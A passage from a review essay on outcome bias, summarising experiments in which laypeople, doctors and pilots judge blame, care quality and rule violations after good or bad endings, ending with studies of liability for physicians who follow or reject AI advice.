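| Farmer's blame (Kneer and Skoczeń) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
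| Farmer's punishment (same study) | 1.18 | 0.63 |

In the bath story, 87% of people who read both endings gave the two mothers identical blame, so a minority produced most of the remaining effect. A smaller majority, 64%, gave them identical punishment. When Kneer and Machery asked another group directly, 87% agreed that the mothers were equally blameworthy, but only 52% agreed that they deserved equal punishment.

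Kneer and Skoczeń use this difference to decide which effects are errors. People who read both versions can see that only luck separates the two characters. If they then treat the characters alike, they evidently don't think luck should matter, so the gap that appears when people read only one version is a mistake by their own standard. If they still treat the characters differently, they consider the result relevant to the judgement. On this argument, blaming the unlucky farmer more is mostly a mistake, while punishing her more partly reflects a principle people accept. Even for punishment, the effect was almost twice as large when people read only one version, so some of it may be a mistake too.

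The argument is stronger for negligence than for blame. About 80% of people who read both flood stories rated the two farmers equally negligent, but blame ratings still differed moderately (d = 0.49), and Kneer and Skoczeń call their evidence on blame tentative. People may also give matching answers because they want to look consistent or remember their earlier rating.

Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants said that outcomes should count, but they had read only one ending and had no luckier or unluckier version to compare it with. In earlier surveys cited by Kneer and Machery, which asked about the general principle, between 63% and 90% of people rejected the idea that luck should make a moral difference. People seem to hold the principle that luck should not matter when a comparison brings it to mind, and to forget it when judging a single case. An accident inquiry has only one case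 to judge unless someone writes out the other ending for comparison.

### How much depends on carelessness

Gavin Nobes, Justin Martin and their colleagues suspect that many supposed effects of results are effects of assumed carelessness. If readers of a story aren't told how careful someone was before causing an accident, they have to guess, and they may assume the person was more careless when the result is worse.

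Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, had 343 participants judge a driver who steers through a pile of leaves because her brother asks her to. The pile hides either sticks or two children, who die. The story described the driver as careful, negligent or reckless, or did not mention her care. Blame depended mainly on how careful she was, and the children's deaths added only about 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When the story did not mention her care, participants blamed her about as much as when it called her negligent. An accident report that leaves out what the operator checked may similarly lead readers to blame the operator as if they had been negligent.

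Punishment was very different, with the deaths adding 5.4 points. When a negligent or reckless driver hit only sticks, 4 of 84 participants wanted her to spend at least a few weeks in jail, compared with 71 of 89 when the same driving killed the children. Even when she had been careful, 14 of 41 wanted to jail her for the deaths.

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) gave 300 participants, most of them British, a story about a man who comes home early and hears noises upstairs although his family is away. He takes a gun or a baseball bat and kills a figure he glimpses in his daughter's room. Depending on the version, the dead man turns out to be a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend. Participants rated the punishment he deserved 2.0 points higher, out of 10, when he had killed the boyfriend, and perceived negligence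 accounted for 1.7 of those points. They also rated his blame 1.1 points higher, and perceived negligence more than accounted for that increase.

This leaves open which judgement came first. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues argue that people see a bad result, want to blame someone, and then exaggerate that person's negligence to justify the blame. Mediation analysis cannot rule this out, because it uses ratings that the same people gave at about the same time. Nobes and colleagues therefore varied the carelessness in a second experiment with 241 people. In a new version, Garmess is unarmed and merely calls out, and the startled visitor falls down the stairs. Ratings of negligence, blame and punishment then stayed low, with no significant difference between the story in which a burglar escaped unhurt and the one in which a boyfriend died. When Garmess carried a weapon, the outcome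 strongly affected the ratings, especially for punishment. If a bad result were enough to make people look for someone to blame, they should have judged the unarmed Garmess more harshly too when the boyfriend died. Nobes and colleagues concede that judgements of negligence and blame may influence each other in some settings.

They conclude that most people punish an accident only if the person was negligent and harm followed. Even people who consider a careless act blameworthy do not punish it if it does no harm.

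Nobes and colleagues also dispute that hindsight bias explains why a worse result suggests more negligence. They argue that people updated sensibly on new information. People who read that the intruder was a burglar had assumed so all along, and may never have considered anyone else. People who read that he was the boyfriend learned that an innocent visitor was possible, and could reasonably conclude that Garmess should have called out first. This also explains why the effect shrinks when people read both endings, since everyone then knows that the visitor might be innocent. Kneer and Skoczeń treat this shrinkage as evidence of a mistake, but it fits both accounts.

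Updating is a plausible explanation where the story leaves the risks vague. It is a much weaker explanation in the bypass case, where everyone knew that 8% of patients die and the physician's rating still fell sharply after a failure.

If the updating account is right about Garmess, the readers who misjudged him were those given the burglar ending, rather than those given the boyfriend ending. He could have thought of an innocent visitor before he went upstairs, whoever was there. Readers with the burglar ending overlooked that possibility and judged him too leniently, while the boyfriend ending only reminded people of a risk that had existed all along. Similarly, a manager at the chemical plant who hears that the temperature fell may never ask whether the panel could have been wrong. Correcting for the effect of results would then mean looking harder at departures that ended well, as well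 as going easier on those that ended badly.

### Lay judges and cases without a broken rule

None of these studies specifically recruited experts in the decisions they described. A control-room supervisor knows more about how often panels fail than a student knows about how often toddlers drown, so a single result might sway the supervisor less. But the supervisor may also know the operator, worry about the next inspection or want to protect the company. The participants had nothing at stake and spent only a few minutes on each story.

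Most of the stories also lack a written procedure. The physician chooses between two permitted options, and the mother breaks no stated rule. Ms Russel's case is closest to the plant operator's, because she drops a precaution she has taken before, but nobody ordered her to take it. A rule could reduce the effect of the result by giving judges another basis for their judgement. It could also increase the effect, because the ending mattered most when Garmess already looked careless, and breaking a rule may make someone look careless from the start.

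The stories about the mother, the farmer and the driver compare a harmful ending with an uneventful one. Nobody in them saves a life or averts a disaster by taking a risk, so they can show how a bad result adds to blame but not whether a good result would earn praise.

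## Experiments in which clinicians and pilots judge their peers

When a hospital or an airline reviews a decision, the reviewers usually do the same job as the person under review. Researchers have given doctors and pilots cases from their own field and changed the endings. The ending clearly affected their judgments in most of the cases, but had almost no effect in a few.

### Anaesthetists and swapped injuries

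Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases from American malpractice claims over anaesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in the severity of the injury. If the real injury was mild and healed, the one in the second version was severe and permanent, and vice versa. They asked experienced anaesthetists whether the care had met an acceptable standard. The anaesthetists were about 30% more likely to call it substandard when the injury was severe.

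Real cases with severe injuries may also involve worse care, which reviewers could have noticed in the details. The researchers helped address this by making some injuries more severe and others less severe. Frederick Cheney discussed the experiment at an international meeting on anaesthesia safety. According to Cooper, in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, each of the 112 reviewers saw only one version of a case, and they judged the care more harshly when the injury was permanent, whether that outcome was real or invented.

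Cheney also described a related study in which pairs of reviewers independently read the same claim files. Their agreement about whether the care was appropriate was fair to good overall, but only slight when the injury was temporary. They agreed more about permanent injuries, possibly because a permanent injury inclined both reviewers to find fault. If so, agreement between two independent investigators of an accident is weaker evidence than it might seem, since both know the accident happened.

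Every patient in the 21 cases was harmed, and every reviewer knew how badly. So, as with the heart operation, the results can't show whether the worse outcomes made reviewers harsher or the less severe ones made them more lenient.

### Doctors who never learned the result

To separate the two, researchers need a group that judges the case without knowing how it ended. Gupta and colleagues (2011) included such a group in *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, a survey of 587 emergency physicians. The physicians rated six cases, ranging from poor to outstanding care, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some read no endings, and the others read a mixture of good and bad ones. Physicians rated every case highest when it ended well and lowest when it ended badly. For middling care, the difference was about one step on a verbal scale, such as from "good" to "average".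 Good endings raised the ratings more than bad endings lowered them.

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues adapted four of these cases for 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. Each doctor read each case with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending, and said whether the care was adequate and how likely a bad result had been. In the headache case, which describes excellent care, the ending made no significant difference to either answer. The table shows the results for the other three cases.

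| Case, and the quality of care it describes | Ending | Doctors who called the care adequate | Average estimate of the chance of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | Good | 88% | 20% |
| | None | 84% | 15% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32% |
| Trauma (below average) | Good | 43% | 32% |
| | None | 31% | 32% |
| | Bad | 9% | 44% |
| Chest pain (poor) | Good | 24% | 38% |
| | None | 8% | 49% |
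| | Bad | 5% | 62% |

In the abdominal pain case, doctors who read that the patient did well answered almost exactly like those who read no ending. Nearly all of the effect came from the bad ending, a perforated appendix, which lowered approval from 84% to 44%. In the chest pain case, the effect came mainly from the good ending, which tripled the share of doctors who found the care adequate. Hardly anyone who read no ending approved of the care, so a bad ending could lower approval only slightly. In the trauma case, the bad ending lowered approval by 22 percentage points and the good ending raised it by 12.

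Some of this lopsidedness is arithmetic, because a figure of 84% can't rise by more than 16 points and a figure of 8% can't fall by more than 8. These limits have less effect on the odds of approval, meaning the number of doctors who approved for each one who didn't. In the abdominal pain case, the bad ending divided the odds by almost seven, while the good ending multiplied them by only 1.4. In the chest pain case, the good ending multiplied the odds by 3.6 and the bad ending divided them by about 1.7. So the lopsidedness is probably real, although each figure comes from only about 60 doctors and the increase from 8% to 24% amounts to about ten people.

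A likely explanation is that an outcome changes people's minds mainly when it contradicts the impression they already had. Doctors may look again for something a colleague missed when good care is followed by a perforated appendix, and wonder whether poor care was really so poor when the patient recovers. The risk estimates partly fit this explanation. In the chest pain case, the good outcome lowered the estimated chance of a bad result by 11 points, so some doctors may have excused the care because they now thought the patient was never in much danger. In the abdominal pain case, the good outcome did not lower the estimate at all.

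The Dutch and American results differ on whether good or bad endings change judgments more. Good endings had the larger effect among the Americans overall, but bad endings had the larger effect among the Dutch doctors in two of the three cases where endings had any effect. The measures may account for part of this difference. An average on a 100-point scale rises when a doctor's opinion goes from "average" to "good", but the share of doctors who call the care adequate changes only when a doctor switches between calling it adequate and inadequate. The American doctors who read endings also saw good and bad ones side by side, with no cases without endings in between, which may have sharpened the contrast. These results don't justify a general claim that blame is stronger than leniency, or the reverse. Both occur, and which is stronger seems to depend on how good the care looked in the first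 place.

### What this means for praise

Judging doctors less harshly after a death would correct only part of the bias. In the chest pain case, some doctors accepted poor care once they knew that the patient had recovered, and a hospital that reviews only deaths would never find such a case. Partly for this reason, Plaum and colleagues recommend evaluating cases regardless of outcome.

Calling care adequate is much weaker than praising it. None of the experiments with doctors asked whether a colleague deserved a commendation, and most of the good outcomes were uneventful recoveries, not rescues. The closest evidence is slight. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes discussion groups in which doctors in north-west England and north Wales considered a patient from a real homicide investigation. The doctors first discussed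 the risks without knowing the outcome, then learned halfway through that the patient had killed someone, had committed suicide or had done neither.

Doctors who heard that nothing bad had happened came to see the original treatment plan far more favourably. Those who heard of a homicide pointed to passages about danger to others they had earlier passed over, much as Fischhoff's students found different sentences relevant depending on who they thought had won the war. The doctors did not change their minds about what they would have done. These results are preliminary and come from ten people, so they are more useful for describing how the shift happens than for estimating how common it is.

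*Outcome bias in clinical decision making and the assessment of our peers*, an essay from Science-Based Medicine, describes how doctors might come to praise a colleague for a lucky result. A doctor who orders every available test will occasionally find a surprising cause for a patient's symptoms. Colleagues remember the catch and think better of the decision, forgetting that the tests were more likely to produce false alarms and needless treatment. The essay argues this without data, but it points out that other doctors may copy the habit, a harm that experiments on blame miss.

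### Passing and failing the same oversight

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, studied people whose job is to grade others. They asked 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam to mark six trainees in written cases. Each trainee settled on one plausible diagnosis and did not consider or test for another. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without thinking of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because of the clot.

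Supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so only the first average is a pass. Yet both versions contained the same account of the trainee's reasoning, including the same omission.

The supervisors also wrote comments, and about 97% of the points they made concerned the trainee's method rather than the result. But they made more critical points when the patient came to harm, 2.35 per case against 1.80. A trainee reading the comments would see fair-sounding remarks about method and could not tell that the outcome had added to them. Similarly, even if every criticism in an accident report concerns the operator's conduct, the accident may still have influenced how hard the investigators looked. When the supervisors marked the trainees again after writing the comments, the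 scores had not significantly changed.

Critical comments were about twice as likely as favourable ones to be specific, so a trainee whose oversight did no harm missed some of the feedback that would have best helped them avoid repeating it.

Knowing the outcome can also affect how many errors investigators find in someone's thinking. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight ambiguous cases and a list of cognitive biases, and asked which biases they could see in the doctor's reasoning. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the ending implied that the diagnosis was right, and 3.45 when it implied that the diagnosis was wrong.

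The participants belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were probably more familiar with these biases than most doctors. But Zwaan and colleagues found almost no agreement among them about which biases were present. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the scores for individual biases ran from 0.000 to 0.044. If a hospital asks a reviewer which bias caused a mistake, the answer will depend heavily on the reviewer, who will also find more biases because they know there was a mistake. Dekker's complaint about investigators who look back from an accident and find a departure from procedure applies here too.

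### Pilots judging flights into bad weather

A pilot flying under visual flight rules steers by what is visible outside the aircraft. Flying into cloud is then dangerous, because a pilot who can't see the horizon may lose track of which way is up and lose control. Walmsley (2016), in *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions*, a doctoral thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, gave 300 pilots the routes and weather reports for five flights under visual flight rules in a small Cessna and asked them to judge the flights. The weather was good enough for each flight to be legal, although Walmsley had based the reports on those from real flights that went into cloud and ended in accidents.

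One group of pilots read that all five flights landed safely at their destinations, another read that all five ran into trouble, and a control group read no endings. In the versions with trouble, two aircraft crashed after entering cloud, one broke its nose gear landing in a field, one entered cloud but got home with help from air traffic controllers, and one diverted to a different airfield and landed without incident.

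| Average rating, from 1 (most favourable) to 9 (least favourable) | Safe landings | No endings | Trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision to fly | 5.01 | 5.33 | 6.02 |
| Risk the pilot took | 5.03 | 5.40 | 5.96 |
| Whether the participant could safely make the same flight | 4.16 | 4.76 | 5.36 |

The difference in decision quality between the safe and troubled flights was fairly large, with a d of about 0.76. On decision quality and risk, however, the control group differed significantly only from the pilots who read about trouble.

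Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey published the experiments, and newspapers reported them. Jose Perezgonzalez, who had co-supervised the thesis, then objected in his *Open letter to The Independent* (2016) to the claim that practically all the pilots had shown bias. He argued that two of the three groups showed no discernible effect, so the fair conclusion was that a majority of pilots were unaffected.

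He was right about the newspaper's claim, since a comparison of group averages can't show how many individuals were biased. But his own figure of 66% has the same flaw. The pilots in the control group had no ending that could bias them, and the others who looked unaffected were those the computer had given safe landings. They might have reacted like everyone else if it had given them crashes. He also described the third group as pilots who had read about a crash, when only two of their five endings were crashes.

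Two other results suggest that good endings may have had an effect. The pilots who read about safe landings rated the decisions 0.32 points better than the control group did, and an experiment with about 100 pilots in each group will often fail to detect a difference that small. When pilots rated whether they could safely make the same flight, the control group was exactly halfway between the other two groups and differed significantly from both. Reading about a safe landing made pilots more willing to go, by as much as reading about trouble made them less willing. This may be the most important of the three ratings for safety, because it concerns what the next pilot does.

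A better objection is that some of the shift may have been sensible. Each pilot read the same kind of ending five times. Someone who reads about five flights that ran into trouble after legal forecasts has some reason to trust such forecasts less, and so to consider such flights riskier and be warier of making them. But that can't fully justify a lower opinion of the pilots in the stories, who had to decide before any of it happened.

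None of these pilots had broken a rule by taking off, unlike some of the clinicians in an experiment by Parker and Lawton (2000).

### Close calls

The pilots' reaction to close calls is in some ways more worrying than their reaction to crashes. *Understanding the past* (Walmsley and Gilbey, 2019) reports a new experiment in which 142 pilots read about people without an instrument rating, the qualification for flying in cloud, who took off in questionable weather (Dolan, 2019, *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons from close-calls*). Some of the flights were uneventful, some ended in a crash, and some were close calls in which the pilot flew into cloud by mistake but turned round and got out.

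The participants thought less of the decision when the flight crashed, but they judged the close calls much like the uneventful flights. This is hard to defend even if results count as evidence, because flying into cloud by mistake suggests that the weather was worse than the pilot had allowed for. The participants should therefore have thought the close call at least a little riskier than the uneventful flight. They seem to have counted both as safe landings and ignored the warning.

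However, the endings that pilots read did not detectably influence their later decisions in this experiment. Walmsley and Gilbey had thought they might, and recruited enough pilots to have a good chance of detecting an effect. The result counts against the fear that reading about other people's lucky flights makes pilots bolder, and it does not fit well with the earlier finding that safe landings made pilots more willing to go.

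Another 62 pilots took part in a test of hindsight bias. They read about three planned flights and estimated the chances that each would be uneventful, would have to turn back or would crash. Ten days later they learned how the flights had ended and tried to recall their estimates. They tended to remember giving the actual ending a higher probability than they had, both when the flight was safe and when it crashed. A pilot who believes the crash was predictable has less reason to wonder whether the same thing could surprise him.

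Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023), in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, turned to pilots qualified to fly by instruments, who can operate in cloud and usually have more training. Sixty of them judged four decisions about weather. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, lists the endings:

- A pilot carries minimum fuel because the forecast is clear, then either lands safely or has to abandon the landing in unexpected bad weather.
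- A pilot flies above the clouds to save fuel, which leads either to nothing or to ice crystals that cause technical problems.
- A pilot continues an approach although the radar shows heavy rain, then either lands safely or meets a downdraft and has to make an emergency climb.
- A pilot lands in freezing rain with no report of how slippery the runway is, and either stops in time or runs off the end.

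Participants rated a decision as better and less risky after a good ending than after a bad one, and said they were more likely to have made it themselves. Two of the bad endings, the abandoned landing and the downdraft, sound more like close calls than accidents, yet pilots in the other experiment had overlooked brushes with cloud. The results may differ because the published averages combine all four decisions, and the overrun may account for a disproportionate share of the effect. Pilots may also take an alarming recovery more seriously than a quiet turn back. Together, the two experiments leave it unclear when pilots treat a near miss as a warning.

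### Experience as a protection

The ending affected experienced pilots about as much as novices in both Paz Goncalves Martins and colleagues' experiment and Walmsley's. The first experiment split 60 pilots into two groups, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference. Walmsley compared 176 experts with 104 novices and also found no sign of one, although the experts were more confident that they could make the flights safely. Walmsley later taught pilots a technique that did little to reduce the effect.

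The results from medicine are similar. Experience made no difference among the Dutch doctors, two-thirds of whom had practiced for at least ten years. Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the effect was concentrated in a few especially prone individuals and found no evidence that it was. This suggests that hospitals can't solve the problem by keeping a few people off review panels.

Experience teaches people what tends to happen, and the doctors who read the headache case without an ending knew that a bad result was unlikely. But expertise helps little in judging a decision apart from its outcome, because in a normal career doctors see every decision together with its result. Even a doctor with twenty years' experience has had almost no practice at judging a decision without knowing how it turned out.

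### Cases in which the ending hardly mattered

The headache case is the clearest exception, since neither the Dutch nor the American doctors judged it significantly differently when the patient did badly. The Dutch doctors put the chance of a bad result at 7% or 8%, whichever ending they read. Plaum and colleagues suggest that everyone recognised the bad result as rare. The quality of the care probably mattered too, because a reviewer who finds nothing to criticise can put the result down to bad luck. Under Bayes' rule, a reviewer who was already nearly certain that the decision was sound should change their mind only slightly after a bad result.

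Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) surveyed 93 British clinicians, and Simon Carley discusses their results in St Emlyn's' *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*. Each clinician scored the care of three patients, who either recovered fully or died shortly after leaving hospital. They rated care for a swollen leg "good" if the patient lived and "poor" if the patient died, so the effect was not limited to headaches. Ratings of care for a different headache patient fell from "adequate" to "poor" if the patient died. For a patient with chest pain, the death made no clear difference. Seniority again did not reduce the effect of the outcome on ratings.

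Carley points out that every case drew the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent. Doctors evidently disagree about what good care is, and much of that disagreement has nothing to do with how the case ended. Banham-Hall and Stevens were more concerned about British hospitals' legal duty to be candid with families. They predicted that hospitals would tell some families that a relative died because of an error when there had been none.

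The most substantial contrary evidence comes from malpractice cases. Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* describes a survey in which Arthur Hartz and colleagues at the University of Iowa asked randomly chosen physicians about cases where a doctor had failed to make the right diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians read a one-page summary and said whether they would have referred the patient. Of the 350 family physicians approached, 219 replied. In some versions the researchers changed the patient's outcome, which barely affected the answers, whereas changing the symptoms affected them substantially.

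In one case a patient with unusual symptoms died of a heart attack, and most of the physicians still thought the doctor had acted adequately. In another, a young woman survived appendicitis after a late diagnosis, and 80% thought the doctor's care was inadequate. These physicians could separate the quality of a decision from the severity of its result.

It is not clear why the readers of the Iowa summaries did so much better than the anaesthetists. One possible reason is that they were asked what they would have done, instead of being asked to grade a colleague. That can't be the whole explanation, since the pilots were also asked whether they could safely make the flight themselves, and the outcome still swayed them. It may also have helped that the Iowa summaries quoted medical experts from both sides of the dispute, so every reader saw a case for the doctor and a case against. Or the difference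 between the outcomes may have been too mild to show much bias. Every case involved a missed diagnosis or referral, so even the better outcomes may have looked like failures, and there were only three altered versions.

The surveys also raise a difficulty for the substitution test, which asks whether a comparable person might have done the same. Most of the physicians, including those whose decision was unusual, assumed that their colleagues would decide as they did. In the three original cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the family physicians would have decided differently from the doctor under review. A single reviewer in the first case could sincerely have given either answer and believed that nearly everyone agreed. Hartz suggested putting the question to a random sample of peers and counting their answers.

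## Experiments in which a rule is broken

The experiments with doctors and pilots mostly varied the result of a decision but not whether the person followed the rules. To learn whether a bad result lowers people's opinion of someone who broke a rule more than their opinion of someone who followed it, researchers have to vary both, and very few have.

### Hospital staff judging colleagues

Parker and Lawton (2000), in *Judging the use of clinical protocols by fellow professionals*, asked 310 British doctors, nurses and midwives to judge a colleague's behaviour in short scenarios. The colleague followed a clinical protocol, deliberately broke one (which Parker and Lawton call a violation), or improvised because no protocol existed. The patient then did well, suffered avoidable discomfort, or suffered more serious but non-fatal harm. Each participant read all nine combinations of behaviour and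 outcome, each in a different story.

In one story, a nurse is about to give a patient her own stored blood after an operation. The protocol requires two members of staff to check the details. Everyone else is busy with an emergency, so the nurse checks the blood carefully alone. In the version that ends badly, the blood is the wrong type and the patient needs emergency treatment.

Doctors considered violations less inappropriate than nurses or midwives did. Midwives disapproved of violations even when the patient did well.

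The participants also rated how likely they would be to report the colleague to a superior, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Lawton and Parker (2002) give the average ratings in *Barriers to incident reporting in a healthcare system*. The table omits the middling outcome, for which the average rating was always between those for the other two.

| Who is judging | Result for the patient | Colleague followed the protocol | Colleague improvised | Colleague violated the protocol |
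|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Good | 1.37 | 1.64 | 2.10 |
| | Bad | 2.05 | 2.12 | 2.97 |
| Midwives | Good | 1.24 | 1.96 | 3.29 |
| | Bad | 2.43 | 3.01 | 3.85 |
| Nurses | Good | 1.85 | 1.83 | 3.15 |
| | Bad | 2.57 | 3.20 | 4.15 |

A bad result made people more willing to report a colleague, but a broken rule had a larger effect. Across all participants, a violation raised the average score for willingness to report by about 1.3 points, while a bad result raised it by about 0.9 compared with a good one. Nurses and midwives were more willing to report a colleague who broke the protocol and did no harm than one who followed it and whose patient suffered. Doctors scored these two cases almost equally.

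Even when a violation ended badly, the doctors' average likelihood of reporting it was just below the midpoint of the scale. Lawton and Parker suggest that many doctors see protocols as a threat to their autonomy, or that doctors regard reporting a colleague as taboo. A taboo on reporting would not by itself explain why doctors also found the violations less inappropriate, so their attitude to protocols probably contributes.

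The participants were volunteers imagining what they would do, and Lawton and Parker suspect that people with a particular interest in risk were more likely to take part. The survey dates from 1998, when written protocols were still spreading through British hospitals, so staff who have worked with protocols for their whole careers might answer differently.

### Whether the result matters more after a departure

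The gap between the scores for good and bad results measures how much the result mattered. Among doctors the gap was 0.87 points after a violation and 0.68 after compliance, and among nurses it was 1.00 and 0.72, as one would expect if departures magnify the effect of results. Among midwives the pattern was reversed, with a gap of 0.56 after a violation and 1.19 after compliance. Across all participants the gap was nearly the same, at 0.84 after a violation and 0.85 after compliance.

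In their own analysis, Lawton and Parker also found no significant interaction between the colleague's behaviour and the result. However, a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the survey could have missed a true difference of about a third of a point.

Willingness to report someone is also an imperfect measure of blame. A nurse who wants a dangerous protocol changed might report a colleague who followed it. The score for compliance that ended badly would then include some reports made without blame, so the outcome could still affect blame more after a violation than after compliance.

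The midwives' answers suggest that a firm belief in a rule can make people less influenced by the result when they judge someone who broke it. The midwives still reacted strongly to the result when the colleague had complied. But judging a colleague by the rule is different from judging them on what was known at the time. The nurse who checked the blood alone may have had good reason not to pull someone away from an emergency, and a judge who looks only at the protocol won't consider whether she did.

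Strict principles do not always reduce the influence of outcomes on judgment. In *Assessing ethical behavior*, Cardy and Selvarajan (2006) had business students and full-time employees studying for an MBA rate the ethics of people described in vignettes. The results those people achieved influenced the ratings in both groups, and the raters' own ethical beliefs did not detectably reduce that influence. A protocol with exact instructions may give a judge a clearer standard than a general belief in honest conduct does.

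Among nurses, the gap between good and bad results was 1.37 points when the colleague improvised, the largest gap in the table. This is consistent with Reason's scheme, in which the result determines whether an act was correct only if there was no rule. The evidence is weak, however, because among doctors the gap was smallest for improvisation.

### Norm theory

Norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller set out in 1986, gave good reason to expect results to affect judgments more after a departure from procedure. It holds that people judge an event by comparing it with the alternatives it brings to mind. People find it easier to imagine something usual in place of something unusual than the reverse. The more easily they can imagine things going differently, the more strongly they react to what happened.

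If the vessel at the chemical plant burst after the operator skipped the valve check, people would immediately think "if only the operator had followed the checklist". If the operator had followed the checklist and the vessel had burst during the four-minute wait, fewer people would think "if only the operator had ignored the checklist". The theory also predicts that people will be more pleased by a rescue that depended on an unusual act than by one that followed the manual.

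In norm theory, the norm is what people expect to happen, which may not be what a written procedure requires. At the petrochemical plant in the survey that Reason cites, someone who used the procedures during maintenance would have been unusual, and after an accident a supervisor might well have thought "if only he had done it the usual way". If doctors in 1998 often worked around protocols, a violation would not have seemed unusual to them, and norm theory would not predict a stronger reaction to its result.

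An act that causes more regret does not always attract more blame. Kahneman and Miller described two men who each picked up a hitchhiker and were robbed by him. One man rarely picked up hitchhikers and the other often did. Most people expected the first man to feel more regret, but they expected others to criticise the second man more. An unusual act makes a bad result more painful to think about, but people may still blame a habitual risk-taker more than someone who took a risk once.

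This matters for operators because an inquiry will often hear both that a departure was against the rules and that everyone did it. The first fact makes it easy to think "if only the operator had followed the rule". The second makes that alternative harder to imagine, but may also make the operator look like a habitual risk-taker. Norm theory alone does not predict which fact will influence the inquiry more.

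### Near misses and missing reports

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Ratings were similar after the near miss and the success, but clearly different after the failure. The experiment varied the result but not whether the manager followed a rule, so it cannot show how near misses affect judgments of departures from procedure in particular.

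Walmsley and Gilbey found the same pattern among pilots. It is no easier to defend here, because a near miss differs from a failure only by luck and so is much the same evidence of the danger the manager accepted.

In further experiments, people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these people were sensibly lowering their estimate of the risk, since a system's survival is some evidence that it is robust. Their results suggested instead that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. If so, a manager could accept that the panel is wrong 2% of the time and still worry about it less after a near miss. A reviewer who checks only whether people can state the right odds would miss this.

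People's reactions to a near miss seem to depend on how they interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin that links greater risk-taking to seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The way an organisation talks about close calls could therefore affect how much risk people take.

An organisation can learn from a near miss only if someone reports it. Gilbey, who studied this problem in aviation with colleagues including Tani and Tsui, writes in *The danger of cognitive biases in the aviation industry* that the outcome overwhelmingly influences whether people report unsafe, unwise or illegal behaviour. They are much more likely to report an unsafe act that ends badly than one that ends well.

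Gilbey's description suggests that the outcome has a stronger effect than it had in the hospital survey, where breaking the rule mattered more than the outcome. The two findings may be compatible, because Gilbey compares unsafe acts with each other, and the outcome may be the most obvious difference between them. The hospital staff also read about colleagues who had followed the protocol, so their answers could reflect whether the rule was broken.

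One argument for reporting mainly bad results is that investigators have limited time and harm is a simple way to set priorities. But most unsound departures in a reliable system do no harm, so a company that hears mainly about failures will miss most of these departures. Lawton and Parker point out that hospitals may also miss bad protocols. Staff said they were unlikely to report a colleague who followed a protocol, even when the patient suffered.

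Whether people report a departure depends on more than its result. *Under-reporting in aviation*, a doctoral thesis from Massey University, identified six factors that affect reporting in studies of people working or planning to work in the industry, including the seriousness of the wrongdoing, the wrongdoer's motive and the reporter's relationship to the wrongdoer. If people excuse good motives, they may be slow to report a well-meant departure even when it was dangerous.

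For *Just Culture in Healthcare Error Management*, Quillivan (2020) gave 247 trainee nurses a story about a medical error and a hospital's response, which was punitive, blameless or based on just culture. The trainees considered the just-culture hospital fairer and more trustworthy, and whether the error had caused harm did not significantly change this preference. But the hospital's policy had no detectable effect on how willing they were to report errors.

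### Jurors judging doctors who reject advice

Some newer experiments compare doctors who follow standard care or an AI system's advice with doctors who depart from it. The patient is harmed in all of them, so they cannot measure how the outcome affects people's judgments, but they show which departures people find hardest to accept after harm has occurred.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment from March 2020 in which a representative sample of American adults judged a physician treating ovarian cancer. In the scenario, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher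 scores meaning more reasonable.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas lay juries typically decide malpractice trials in the United States. The table combines the results of both studies.

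| Treatment the physician gave | Americans (Tobia and colleagues) | Americans (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German laypeople (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German physicians (Tacconelli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
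| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

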